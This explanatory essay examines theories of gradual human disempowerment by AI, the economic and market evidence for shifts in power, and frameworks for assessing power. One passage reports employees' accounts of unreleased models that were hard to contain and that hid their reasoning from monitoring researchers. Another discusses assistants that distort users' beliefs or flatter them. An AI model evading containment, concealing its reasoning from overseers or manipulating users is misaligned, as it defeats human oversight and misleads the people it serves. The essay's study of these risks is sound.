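Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may stay rich but lose their share of influence. Relative disempowerment could look like success, with a growing economy, less crime and better public services. People would still vote, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

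For culture, Kulveit and colleagues use the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of them make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish while AI systems produced most of what people read and watched.

Suppose people direct all of an economy's spending, £100 billion a year. Decades later, spending has grown to £2,000 billion a year, of which people direct £200 billion and companies run by AI systems direct the rest. If prices are unchanged, people can buy twice as much as before, although their share of spending has fallen from 100% to 10%.

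A shrinking share of wealth matters most for things that nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose everyone, including the AI-run companies, spends a tenth of their budget on renting land. People used to spend £10 billion and get all of it. Now they spend £20 billion out of a total of £200 billion, so they get only a tenth of the land despite having twice as much money. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to become absolute partly because AI systems will outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

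Until then, relative disempowerment is the hardest change for harm categories to capture, because it may not count as a harm in any of them, as with the hospitals' scan-reading software. The AI systems may make fewer mistakes than the officials they replaced, and people who have lost their jobs may have more money than before. Even wages may not serve as a warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

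Some taxonomies have suitable headings, such as the MIT repository's loss of human agency, devaluation of human effort, and power centralization. But a team that relied on complaints to detect these problems might miss them for a long time, because satisfied people rarely complain, and combining the teams' results would not help. Relative disempowerment is therefore a strong argument for measuring influence directly, though it does little to show that silos are to blame.

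*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three possibilities that Bales distinguishes. AI could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. A prosperous society could be disenfranchised without much domination or incapacitation, which most harm categories are better suited to detecting.

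Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of influence:

- the share of the economy produced by AI, counted separately from labour and capital
- the share of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make
- the amount that AI systems spend without supervision
- the share of widely read or watched content that people mainly create
- the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them

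All of these could change without any loss of control. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that research since 1954 has found that statistical predictions can beat human judgement in some fields, so handing over more decisions may often be sensible. A pensioner who lets an adviser manage her savings has not lost control of them if she can dismiss the adviser and understand what happened to the money. It is more informative to ask whether people can still take a decision back. Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing helpful delegation from harmful displacement among the unsolved research problems.

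### Where the two theories differ

| | Accumulative hypothesis | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What weakens | Society's ability to recover from shocks | Institutions' need for people |
| Main driver | Disruptions that amplify one another | Competitive pressure to replace people with AI |
| Trigger | An event that sets off the collapse | None needed |
| Result | Irreversible collapse | Loss of influence, possibly while institutions run smoothly |
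| What separate teams might find | Many moderate harms | Possibly no harm |

A government policy that reduces the risk of collapse could also reduce citizens' influence. If AI systems ran power grids and hospitals more reliably than people do, society would recover from shocks more easily but would need people less. If the systems kept breaking down, employers would have to keep skilled staff.

The two dangers could also occur together. People who no longer practise running a grid will find it harder to restart one when the AI system fails.

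The argument about silos fits the accumulative hypothesis better, because somebody who compared the teams' files could see resilience falling.

### Who would own the machines

Many critics accept that AI could replace most human work but doubt that everyone would lose power. The AI researcher Tom Davidson details this objection in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes. He argues that if people own the AI systems and the companies that use them, the income from AI will go to people. In the example above, the £1,800 billion that AI-run companies direct would then belong to human shareholders. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could drive those wages down by quickly making more systems, or governments could tax them heavily.

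But few people own much capital, so Davidson expects a severe concentration of economic power. The leaders of a few states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time if they were losing it. Davidson therefore guesses that everybody losing power, even though AI systems do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

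Duvenaud replies, in Robert Wiblin's interview *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' could still kill democracy* (2025), that ownership may not be enough. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly did not share in the wealth that industry created. This is a good example of owners losing relative power without anyone taking their property. However, the aristocrats lost that power to other people, which is closer to Davidson's prediction. Modern investors can also buy shares in a new industry much more easily than an eighteenth-century landowner could.

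It is harder to know whether owners would remain in control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems may act too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise. Most shareholders already receive dividends without knowing much about how their companies work, so ignorance alone doesn't deprive them of income. Owners would lose control if the AI systems stopped acting in their interests and nobody could detect this or intervene.

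Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand and solve it, perhaps with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the tools for solving it, such as votes, strikes and public debate, would weaken in the meantime. Davidson then tries to build the best case for their view. Companies might stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and customers might prefer systems that flatter them, so few people would hear the warnings. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, though still not very likely.

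Zvi Mowshowitz finds the theory more plausible. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he regards gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment, because he expects people to voluntarily give AI systems more and more power.

The dispute over who ends up with power may make little difference to most people, since a factory worker who loses all influence is not much better off if a hundred shareholders keep theirs. It does affect which remedies would work. Wider share ownership or competition policy might prevent power from concentrating among a few people, but would do little if the companies' owners had lost control too.

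### What economists and political scientists add

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of the economy will probably approach zero eventually. This supports the theory's premise that the economy could come to need much less human work, though the essay takes no position on whether wages will rise or fall in absolute terms. It also allows that labour's share could settle at a low level, say below 5%, or stay higher only because a few star entertainers earn a great deal. Neither outcome would give ordinary workers much bargaining power.

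Jacobs and Zamparelli, in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, describe how voters can push in the opposite direction by limiting automation. In their model, automation raises output but reduces labour's share of income, so people who live mainly on wages want less automation than people who live mainly on investments. If wealth is more concentrated than labour, a democracy in which each person has one vote will choose less automation than a competitive market would.

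Voters can slow this loss of influence only while votes decide policy. Competition between countries may also prevent them from doing so. MacInnes and colleagues (2024) argue in *International Studies Quarterly* that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Kulveit and colleagues, who cite them, worry that countries that limit AI to protect their citizens' influence will fall behind those that don't. An international agreement could reduce this pressure, but governments would have to reach it while they still needed their voters.

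### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a more general criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). Jedlička objects that both theories include only reinforcing feedback, in which one problem makes the next worse, and leave out balancing feedback, in which a problem provokes a response that reduces it. As a result, society in both theories slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition.

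Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its actual effects. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If workers believe AI has cost them their jobs, they may organise against it even when bad management was to blame. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI, and activists have gone on hunger strike to stop its development.

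Such conflicts could split societies. Jedlička imagines "AI loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, confronting people who have lost work or freedom because of it. The loyalists could also include people who grow so fond of AI companions that they defend them politically. Others may resist AI because they feel it restricts their choices.

Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform across countries as Kulveit and colleagues suggest when they call it "global and permanent". Jedlička points out that the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and that China's government controls companies more tightly.

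Jedlička calls the most dramatic possibility a social singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development, such as the start of an intelligence explosion. A social singularity happens when the expectation of that threshold produces a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development or use. It could come before the technological singularity and might even prevent it.

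Both theories consider more than reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries on the way to collapse, and says researchers need to find the point at which balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage. The MISTER scenario also includes riots and wars, although they only make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They discuss strikes, protests, regulation and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken each of them.

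The disagreement is about how strong resistance would be. Neither theory provides an estimate of how hard people would resist or how much resistance it would take to change course, and nor does Jedlička. The historical examples don't settle the question. The machine-breakers resisted actively, but Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived.

The timing of resistance may matter more than how determined people are. Screenwriters can win concessions because studios still need their scripts. If implicit alignment works as Kulveit and colleagues describe, a strike is most effective before AI can do the job and nearly useless afterwards. People would then have to resist while the harm was still small or uncertain, which is when separate teams would be reporting acceptable results.

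Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could entrench the powerful for decades. Jedlička also concedes that although societies have often corrected their mistakes with earlier technologies, there is no guarantee they could do so with AI systems more intelligent than people.

### What would count against each theory

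Recovery times are a better test of the accumulative hypothesis than a long period without a collapse, which its supporters could explain by saying that the trigger had not yet come. If AI is weakening society's resilience, similar power cuts, cyberattacks and market shocks should spread further and take longer to repair as AI use grows. Shocks that spread less far and ended sooner, especially in the places that used AI most, would count against the hypothesis. So would large increases in disinformation or job losses that left the other parts of society no more fragile than before.

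The most important claim to test in the theory of gradual disempowerment is the third, that institutions become less responsive when they need people less. Researchers could look for countries or industries where AI had taken over most of the work and check whether governments still followed public opinion and people could still get decisions reversed. If institutions stayed responsive for many years, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If human labour kept its share of the economy even after AI could do nearly every job more cheaply, the theory's starting assumption would be wrong.

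The evidence would favour Davidson's version, power concentration, if AI systems made most decisions but a small group of owners could still overrule them and did so when it suited them. Researchers could test this on a small scale by asking owners or officials to try to reverse randomly chosen AI decisions and recording how often they succeeded.

These tests need clearer definitions than researchers now have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military AI, no formal framework clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests that once one exists, studies that follow institutions over time might detect the loss of human influence before its worst effects.

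Studies of individual users can supply only part of the evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines situational disempowerment, in which, for example, using AI distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not authentically their own. If human-AI teams with this problem outcompeted all-human teams, important work could drift away from human values. But Sharma and colleagues describe the loss in Kulveit's scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive, so finding situational disempowerment would not establish that this broader loss is occurring.

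Jedlička's view is the hardest to test, because it allows for revolt, regulation, suppression, or decades of calm before any of them. Jedlička accepts that it is not a complete predictive model and that future work should specify when each mechanism becomes decisive. Researchers could start by studying places where AI had caused large job losses and voters could still remove their government. If protests there repeatedly failed to change how companies or officials used AI, resistance would seem to be a much weaker check than Jedlička supposes.

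## Evidence on whether AI is shifting power

Some of the data needed to test these theories already exist, although they were mostly collected for other reasons. Most are American, and none measures power directly. They can show that somebody has gained or lost income, alternatives or control, but researchers still have to judge whether the change will last and whether AI caused it.

### Workers' share of income

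The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. It could fall because owners are gaining at workers' expense, which would be a sign of power concentration, or because the economy needs human work less, which could lead to human disempowerment.

Workers' share of income in US nonfarm businesses was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series going back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the same quarter, according to Commerce Department data reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year 2026 is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

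The labour share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. If output per hour rose by 2.5% in a year and real pay by 1%, a share of 53.5% would fall to 52.7% (53.5 × 1.01/1.025). Workers would be slightly richer, so their loss would only be relative.

AI has probably contributed little so far to the fall in the American labour share. The decline began around 2000, more than twenty years before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable large firms. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by four Federal Reserve economists, found small and somewhat mixed effects of AI on the labour market, mainly on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The economists think productivity growth has picked up mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

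AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone, if companies that sell chips and computing power make very large profits. Their owners would gain, but the economy would depend on people as much as before.

### The wider economy

If AI were already doing a large part of the economy's work, productivity should have risen noticeably. The economist Jason Furman sees only signs that are "debatable and not large". *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the boom in data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending above the earlier trend reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom.

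These estimates exclude any productivity gains, so they cannot show how much work AI does. But they do show that a very large investment can leave most of the economy largely unchanged. Carollo and colleagues add that AI use is growing fast, although most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

This is evidence against widespread human disempowerment now, since institutions that still need people's work have a reason to keep those people satisfied. It is weaker evidence about the future. In the simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so an economy heading for that collapse might look fairly normal for years.

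### Who owns the computers

American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, according to Furman. Training one leading model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips. Carollo and colleagues describe how the few companies that develop most leading American models either build this capacity or buy or lease it, particularly from large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A model developer can therefore have a lot of power over its customers while depending on a cloud company for computing capacity.

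Ownership is also concentrated by country. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that a few rich countries have priority access to advanced chips and legal authority over them, while other countries have to rent them. A government that rents could lose access because of a decision made abroad.

These facts show that ownership is concentrated, but not that it is becoming more so. Researchers would need to compare each owner's share of computing capacity from year to year to show that. Share prices provide indirect evidence. Furman calculates that seven companies accounted for roughly 40% of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's launch. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. These figures imply that their share of the market's total value grew from roughly a seventh to roughly a quarter.

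AI is very likely the main cause of this increase, because these companies are the most involved in building AI infrastructure. But a company's market value mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and those expectations can change quickly. Furman warns that the gains could disappear. If they did, they would have been a temporary advantage rather than a lasting shift in power, although the companies would still own the data centres.

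### Who sells the models

The market for models is concentrated too. Trout and colleagues estimated that three developers hold over 80% of the market for models that others build on. Carollo and colleagues report that AI-related revenue has grown rapidly and that model developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output.

Revenue by itself is a poor measure of power, because a company can earn a lot even when its customers could easily go elsewhere. This is partly true of AI developers, since many companies that build applications keep a backup model from another supplier. Better measures would be how long customers take to switch and how many have tried and failed. A hospital that has built its records, staff training and safety checks around one model, for example, may struggle to switch even to an equally good one.

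A single estimate of market share also cannot show a trend. Even if the leading developers' share stayed the same, their influence would grow as more organisations came to rely on AI, because 80% of a larger market affects more people.

### How quickly open models catch up

Customers have more bargaining power if they can use an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. A supplier can raise the price of a closed model or withdraw it, but cannot take back weights that a customer has already downloaded.

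The best open models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now leads with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

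Other estimates vary with the method and the subject. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at three months in October 2025, and now puts it at four months for the period since January 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, compares the lengths of software tasks that open and closed models can handle. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in hacking and defending computer systems.

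| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability, average | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open model | 3 months |
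| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best American open model | 6 months |

The gap for open models shows no clear trend. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, the later DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was 64 days behind. The date of measurement also matters, because the gap for any one open model grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one.

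Open models lag behind closed ones in capability by only a short time, but few people seem to use them. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of Americans who used AI used open models, and payment data suggesting a similarly low figure for businesses. Open models have gained more ground on services that let developers switch easily between models, which may be an early sign of wider adoption.

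Open weights don't remove dependence on computers either. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, loading it takes about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. Few hospitals own machines with that much memory, and many would have to rent them, possibly from Amazon, which made the model. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. Users can keep the version they have, but they rely on the developer for the next one.

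Governments could reverse some of this openness. Mozilla notes that the US government considered banning open weights this year and decided against it. Existing copies would have kept working under a ban, but American developers might have stopped releasing new open models.

### Models kept inside companies

All of these comparisons use models that the public can buy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who describe far more powerful unreleased models. Some public evidence supports this, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

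Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a rival that is three months behind the released version is seven months behind the company. Without test scores for the internal models, outsiders cannot calculate the actual gap.

The gap may also become permanent for some models. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep their most advanced models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage.

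A team concerned with misuse might record such a decision as a success because criminals could not use the model, while a team concerned with power would see that a few companies had kept a capability nobody else could buy, copy or examine. Both teams would be right. The companies could share some of the benefits by selling products built with the model, but they would decide who got what.

The people Mills interviewed also said that the strongest models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the models hid their reasoning from the researchers monitoring them. If so, the companies may have less power over these models than outsiders imagine. The interviews are anonymous, and employees who worry about a model may be more willing to talk than others. But accounts from two dozen sources are enough to suggest that the publicly available figures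 are a minimum estimate of the companies' lead.

### What happens to individual users

*Gradual Disempowerment* concerns whole societies, but two of its co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked with Anthropic researchers on *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), a study of individuals. It examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

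The researchers consider people situationally disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not true to their values, or act against those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that does not reflect their position.

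A transcript rarely shows what somebody really values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these distortions. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, the rating might be mild if the assistant fails to correct a wrong statistic, and severe if it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

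Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, an assistant that handles 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

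The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory or regretting a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

The ratings are too imprecise to put much weight on the exact figures. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, many moderate cases could still be counted as severe. Such mistakes especially distort estimates of rare events. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that error alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the measured rate.

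To look for a trend, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards more personal topics can't explain all of the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell.

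Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. A company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction would count many of these conversations as successes. Users who regretted acting on the assistant's advice were the exception, and their ratings were well below average.

The study does not measure society-wide disempowerment. Someone who understands the world perfectly, knows what they value and acts accordingly would not be situationally disempowered, even if their government ignored them. A voter misled by a chatbot would still have a vote. The researchers saw only single conversations with one company's assistant, and they leave to future work the structural forms of disempowerment, in which AI narrows the actions available to people.

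### State power

Evidence on whether AI gives governments more power over citizens is mostly individual cases and arguments, and there is no regular statistic like the labour share. The Dutch benefits scandal shows that an algorithm can help officials direct an existing power at particular people, but most of that power came from the law. A count of surveillance cameras would show what a government can see, but not whether people can challenge what officials do with the information.

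Irwin and colleagues consider a less visible change, in where governments get their money. They fear that states that depend on taxes from AI companies would lose their reason to look after citizens, as can happen in states that depend on oil. To show how the labour share limits taxation, they use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. The most a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP, is *s*/(1 + *εs*), where *s* is the labour share and *ε* describes how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. With *ε* set to 1 for simplicity, a labour share of 60% gives a maximum of 0.6/1.6, or 37.5% of GDP, and a labour share of 20% gives 0.2/1.2, or about 17%.

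Most governments still depend heavily on people's work at today's labour share, so this remains a warning about the future. The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks, because Irwin and colleagues wrongly list Saudi Arabia and Oman, alongside Venezuela, as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in how the state is run.

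### Whether the indicators move together

| Indicator | Latest figure | Recent direction | Is AI the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American labour share | 52.7% | Falling | Probably only a small part |
| Seven AI-related companies' share of stock market gains since ChatGPT | About two-fifths | Their share of total value has grown | Very likely the main cause |
| Three model developers' share of their market | Over 80% | Unknown | Yes, since AI created the market |
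| Lag of the best open model | About 3 months | No clear trend | Not applicable |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | Moderate and severe cases rising among rated conversations | Unclear |

The indicators do not all move together. The labour share began to fall decades before the AI companies' boom, while open models have stayed a few months behind closed ones throughout the past year. Those that do move together are not independent. One wave of investment has raised both the companies' share prices and the number of data centres they own, so these count as roughly one piece of evidence. The figures also come from different populations and periods, so nobody could combine them into a single score the way the regulator did in the worked example.

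The evidence that AI is concentrating power is fairly good but incomplete. A few companies control the leading models and much of the computing capacity used to run them, and AI has made some of these companies far more valuable. It is less clear that their customers have lost the ability to refuse their terms, because several developers compete and open models are close behind. This could change quickly if the companies stopped releasing their best models.

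The evidence for human disempowerment is weak. Most firms hardly use AI, its effects on jobs and productivity are small, and severe cases among individual users are rare. The most worrying evidence is the employees' account of models that are hard to control, but it concerns tests inside companies, not institutions that have stopped responding to people. The available figures might miss the early stages of disempowerment, since none of them measures how many important decisions people have handed to AI systems or how many they could still take back.

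## Ways of joining the categories, and the case for keeping them apart

The available figures do not measure how many decisions people could still take back, so anyone worried about a shift in power needs another way to look for one. One approach is to ask about power directly, and another is to keep the existing harm categories and map how they affect one another. There are also good reasons to do neither and to keep working on one kind of harm at a time.

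### Starting from power

In *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, a short article in *Nature*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri (2020) proposed asking instead how AI shifts power. Kalluri wrote that most AI researchers try to give decision makers accurate information, and very few try to help the people whom the data describe. Those people, Kalluri argued, need ways to investigate, contest, influence or even dismantle AI systems.

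An assessor could turn these four abilities into questions. For example, if a landlord uses software to score people who apply for a flat, can a rejected applicant find out that the landlord used it, and what data it had? Does anyone have to listen to an objection? Do tenants have any say in how the software works, and could they get it withdrawn? The answers don't depend on how accurate the software is. Kalluri points out that accurate and efficient systems are not good for everyone. Software that correctly predicted which tenants would complain about repairs would mainly help landlords avoid renting to them.

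Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, apply Kalluri's question to AI training data. "Studying up" is an anthropologist's term for research on powerful people, whom anthropologists had mostly neglected. Their opening example is Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. In 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because its software failed to recognise their names as real. If the problem is bias, the remedy is to train the software on more names like theirs. Miceli and colleagues consider this approach "not wrong" but insufficient, because Facebook would still decide what counts as a real name, and nobody would have asked whether it needed the rule.

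Reducing bias in facial recognition could also worsen privacy and surveillance. Miceli and colleagues cite a study in which commercial systems that guess a person's gender were up to 44 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. More varied photographs could narrow the gap, but somebody has to collect them, perhaps without permission, and the police could use the improved system to watch people it had previously failed to recognise. A team that measured only bias would report progress without detecting either harm.

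Miceli and colleagues also interviewed people in Argentina and Venezuela who label data for AI companies. One retired Venezuelan labelled data to supplement a monthly pension worth about one dollar. Workers in Argentina earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour. Many researchers treat these workers' personal opinions as a source of bias to be corrected. Miceli and colleagues reply that the workers label data according to clients' instructions, and that crowdworkers who disobey risk losing access to the platform. People who badly need the money are unlikely to tell a client that the instructions are wrong. A labour problem can therefore produce errors that look like bias, and DeepMind's taxonomy would have missed this connection because it left out data labellers' working conditions.

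An assessor who followed this approach would interview data workers about their conditions and clients about their priorities and commercial pressures. A dataset's documentation would record what the data contain, who chose the categories, and how workers applied them. This work is slow, and Miceli and colleagues think it requires social scientists.

Their paper is a commentary and does not measure how often talk of bias displaces talk of power. They acknowledge that research on bias and research on power exist side by side, and they call for more dialogue between the two. Researchers could test their claim about dependence by giving data workers faulty instructions, guaranteeing half of them that objecting would not reduce their pay, and comparing how many in each half objected. If the protected workers objected no more often than the others, fear of losing income would not explain their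 silence.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, offer a more systematic way to start from power. They divide society into four actors: people, the state, enterprises and AI itself. Each actor can hold five kinds of power:

- **Economic:** control over money, work and other resources.
- **Epistemic:** control over data and what people accept as fact.
- **Narrative:** influence over how people interpret those facts.
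- **Authoritative:** the ability to give orders that others regard as legitimate.
- **Physical:** the use or threat of force, and control over movement and space.

An assessor would fill in the resulting grid of 20 cells and then list the checks each actor has on the others. For example, workers can strike against a company, and a state can enforce competition law against it. The assessor would watch for changes and decide in advance what would trigger action, such as a certain level of market concentration or the repeated failure of a check. People affected by AI could also report that a check had failed. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn policymakers not to mistake a temporary surge in power for a structural change.

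In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat this case as evidence that the authority people give to AI is fragile. It is also evidence that a check worked, because the students got the decision reversed.

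The least convincing part of the framework is its treatment of AI as an actor. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues apply the term when others have to adapt to a system, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. They stress that this does not make the system conscious or give it legal rights. But the exam algorithm was in use only because officials chose it, and an assessor who recorded its influence under "AI" might pay less attention to those officials. With the scan-reading software, the power belonged to the firm that sold it. A separate column for AI would be more useful where no owner or official could overrule the system.

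The paper is largely conceptual. It does not score any real country or give values for the triggers, and it leaves open who should be accountable when a decision involving AI causes harm.

### Mapping the links

Link maps start from the existing headings, or from a list of causes, and show how they affect one another. Kilian names trust, power and incentives as three basic drivers of structural risk, and looks for each at several levels, from individuals and companies up to the whole world. An army that rushes an untested AI system into service because it fears a rival's system would be an example of distrust between states.

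The assessor then draws arrows between the drivers and the harms, some of which form loops. For instance, disinformation may reduce trust, which leads governments to respond with their own AI-written messages, and trust falls further. A government that looked only at its opponents' disinformation might not notice its own part in the loop.

Kilian also proposes an index of structural risk, on a scale such as 1 to 100, with four dimensions: how fast AI is spreading, how far companies and armies have built it into their work, whether policy is becoming stronger or weaker, and how much people depend on AI. Analysts could feed the results into simulations, but Kilian has not yet calculated the index or run any simulations. Power is one of the three drivers but is not among the four dimensions, so a country that depended on one AI supplier might get a similar score to a country that depended equally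 on ten.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* contains much of the information needed for a link map. It lists 13 systemic risks, including power, and 50 sources of risk, including dependency on providers and "winner-take-all dynamics". But it lists each set alphabetically and does not match the sources to the risks. Matching them would mean considering 650 combinations. Some of the listed sources would also make this difficult, such as harms that are hard to perceive or measure, and systems so complex that nobody can establish what caused what.

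The 2025 *Expert Assessment* of AI's environmental risks has a simpler scheme with three levels: the structural conditions that shape AI development, the mechanisms that amplify harm, and the eventual impacts on nature and society. An assessor can start with one condition, such as concentrated power, and trace it to the damage it contributes to, without considering every possible combination.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) links economic conditions instead of harms. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI capabilities possible, and those capabilities may raise productivity. Expected productivity then attracts more finance. The assessor looks for parts of this chain that no longer match, such as spending on data centres that has grown much faster than the productivity meant to pay for it.

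Herrera's framework combines a link map with questions, based on Strange's idea of structural power, about who controls each stage and how easily users could replace what they rely on. It adds to the usual checks on safety, accuracy and fairness, which Herrera calls "indispensable". Herrera presents the framework's claims as ideas for others to test.

### A small influence matrix

An influence matrix assigns a number to each link in a link map. Suppose analysts take five harms, similar to those the regulator's teams tracked in the worked example, and score how much each directly worsens each of the others, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). The scores below are invented.

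| How much this harm worsens: | Bias | Privacy | Misinformation | Labour | Security | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | – | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Privacy | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Labour | 1 | 0 | 2 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Security | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 5 |
| **Column total** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

Security breaches get a 3 for their effect on privacy because they often expose personal records. Privacy violations get a 2 for their effect on misinformation because leaked details help people aim false messages at those most likely to believe them. Job losses also get a 2 for misinformation, since a newspaper that has dismissed half its journalists will check fewer claims.

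A harm's row total measures how much it drives the others, and its column total measures how much the others drive it. Subtracting the column total from the row total gives +2 for privacy, +1 for security, 0 for bias and labour, and −3 for misinformation. Privacy is therefore the main driver and misinformation is mostly an outcome. A government that could tackle only one harm might choose privacy, hoping to reduce the others as well.

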